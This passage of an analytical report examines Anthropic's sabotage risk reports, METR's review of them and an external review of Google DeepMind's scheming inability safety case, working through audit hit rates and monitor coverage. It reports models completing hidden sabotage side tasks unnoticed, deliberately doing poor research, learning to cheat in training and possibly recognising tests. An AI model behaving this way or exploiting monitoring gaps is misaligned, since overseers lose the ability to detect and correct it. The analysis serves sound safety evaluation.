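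The white-box results supported the report's conclusion but did not change it. They agreed with the behavioural tests, which had found no sign of a consistent dangerous aim. Anthropic rated the risk "very low but not negligible", as it had in the pilot, which had no white-box results. Anthropic says it does not understand its models' internal states well enough to draw a definite conclusion from them, and compares this to neuroscience, which cannot yet rule out that a person is lying.

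Anthropic again cites exercises with test models as evidence that its audits work. The last column of the next table shows the lowest hit rate consistent with each result at 95% confidence, calculated as before and treating the test models as independent.

| Exercise | Test models caught | Lowest plausible hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Automated audit of models instructed to behave oddly | 7 of 10 | 39% |
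| Automated audit of models that learned to cheat in realistic training | 4 of 4 | 47% |
| Person and AI agent looking for overt saboteurs | 3 of 3 | 37% |

Even the second result would support a risk-reduction factor of only 1.9. One of the three models that the first audit missed was deliberately doing poor research, which is among the pathways that concern Anthropic. There is even less evidence on false alarms. In the third exercise, the auditors correctly cleared two harmless models, which is consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as 78%. Anthropic says its methods have improved since then, but it has not repeated all the exercises with its newest tools or on its most capable models.

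Anthropic's monitoring of its main coding tool covered at least 10% of prompts from most users. The company had tested parts of its monitoring but not the system end to end. If a monitor covers a tenth of a model's actions and catches half of the harmful ones it covers, it catches 5% of harmful actions overall. Improving it to catch 60% of those it covers raises the overall rate to 6%, while doubling its coverage instead raises the rate to 10%. Even these rates may be enough when a model takes a long series of harmful actions. Over 50 independent harmful actions, the chance of catching at least one is 92% with the original monitor and 95% with the more accurate one.

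#### METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the overall rating, but METR was "uncertain" about the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned aims from Anthropic's tests. It thought the model might recognise the tests as artificial. It also knew of some less serious misbehaviour that the tests had missed, which suggested there might be more. Anthropic had not said how often, or in what way, the model would have to misbehave to change the company's belief that the model had no dangerous aims. Without such a threshold, a more sensitive audit could find more misbehaviour without changing the conclusion.

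METR says it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. This may be good evidence, but it comes too late to inform the decision to release, so a developer that needs it to reach a conclusion is in effect using the release as part of the test.

When Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 in SHADE-Arena, the model completed its hidden side task unnoticed 18% of the time, even though a monitor could read its reasoning. The monitor may not have caught all of the other 82%, because some of those attempts may have failed without being noticed. Anthropic later told METR that the experiment had methodological problems and that the true success rate was probably lower than 18%. METR became slightly less worried about the model's ability to hide sabotage, but slightly more inclined to suspect undiscovered problems in the other experiments.

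METR's agreement was more than a formality, since another of its 2026 reviews, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion.

#### What changed a rating

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". According to AI/TLDR's *Daily Digest* (2026), the change reflected greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity tests, and the model had not failed an alignment test. If that account is right, the change came from observing what models did, as did METR's extra confidence in Opus 4.6.

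The same document disclosed an eleven-month gap in the coverage of one of Anthropic's classifiers, which the company had not noticed at the time. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) links this gap to a worse rating for known chemical and biological weapons. A classifier can't catch anything in traffic it doesn't process, so a long gap in coverage can easily let more through than a ten-point improvement in accuracy would catch.

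### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

Google DeepMind published a safety case in 2025 arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. According to the safety case, a model would need both stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and at least a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm. The company used tests of both abilities to argue that the model lacked at least one of them.

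Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months examining Google DeepMind's scheming inability safety case, mostly without the company's involvement. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), they found that the stealth tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model was bad at those particular tests, but only weak support to the claim that it would lack the necessary stealth in real use. They reached the same verdict on situational awareness. They also doubted that tests of a model's behaviour could ever provide enough assurance by themselves for such a critical decision, because the safety claim is about dangerous abilities inside the model. White-box tools might provide some of the missing evidence, though the reviewers did not evaluate any.

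The reviewers also questioned the safety case's assumption that people under normal supervision cannot cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally stealthy. They gave two counterexamples. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Only the CrowdStrike failure exceeds the reviewers' own billion-dollar threshold for severe harm. No one tried to conceal anything in either case, so a better detector of hidden aims would not have prevented them.

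#### Why a gain needs a target

The reviewers' most important finding about detection evidence is that the safety case sets no quantitative targets for reducing risk. They say that without targets, nobody can determine how good the evidence has to be.

For instance, in the invented example, the new tool raises the audit's risk-reduction factor from 2 to 2.5. The next table shows how much that increase matters under four possible targets. It also shows about how many independent test models the developer would need to show with 95% confidence that the new audit met each target, if the audit caught 60% of the test models.

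| Required factor | Old audit | New audit | Test models needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Meets it | Meets it | 15 |
| 2.2 | Falls short | Meets it | 250 |
| 2.4 | Falls short | Meets it | 2,400 |
| 10 | Falls short | Falls short | No number is enough |

The developer would meet the first target without the improvement, meet the next two only with it, and miss the last even with it. Without a target, the developer can still say that the tool removes a fifth of the misses, and may have good reason to use it. But the developer can't say that the tool made the model safe enough to release, or whether testing the tool on 250 models was enough.

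Google DeepMind may not have intended the document to be relied on so heavily. The reviewers could not tell whether the company had used it in deciding to release Gemini 2.5 Pro or had published it only as research.

### Reasons for judging in words

Anthropic says it gives no probability because it doesn't understand the pathways well enough for its staff to agree on one. Bowman adds that in other industries, a "safety case" usually implies rigorous methods and decades of failure statistics, which AI developers don't have, so the company calls its documents risk reports. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) also explain that they are describing the risk as they see it, and that the name avoids implying that the company has reached some level of risk fixed in advance.

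The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case similarly reported their judgements in words. They considered calculating how much more likely each test result would be if the safety claim were true than if it were false, but the probabilities would have been highly subjective, several of the tests overlapped, and the main disagreements were about whether the tests measured the right thing.

These are good reasons not to publish a probability of catastrophe, but weaker reasons to leave out a monitor's hit rate on test models, the share of a model's activity the monitor covers, or the amount of misbehaviour that would change Anthropic's mind. Anthropic can measure the first two and decide the third. It has also been willing to estimate relative reductions, such as the halving it expected from monitoring experimental agents. Readers could check such an estimate against later results, but there is very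 little they could check in a change from "moderate" to "strong".
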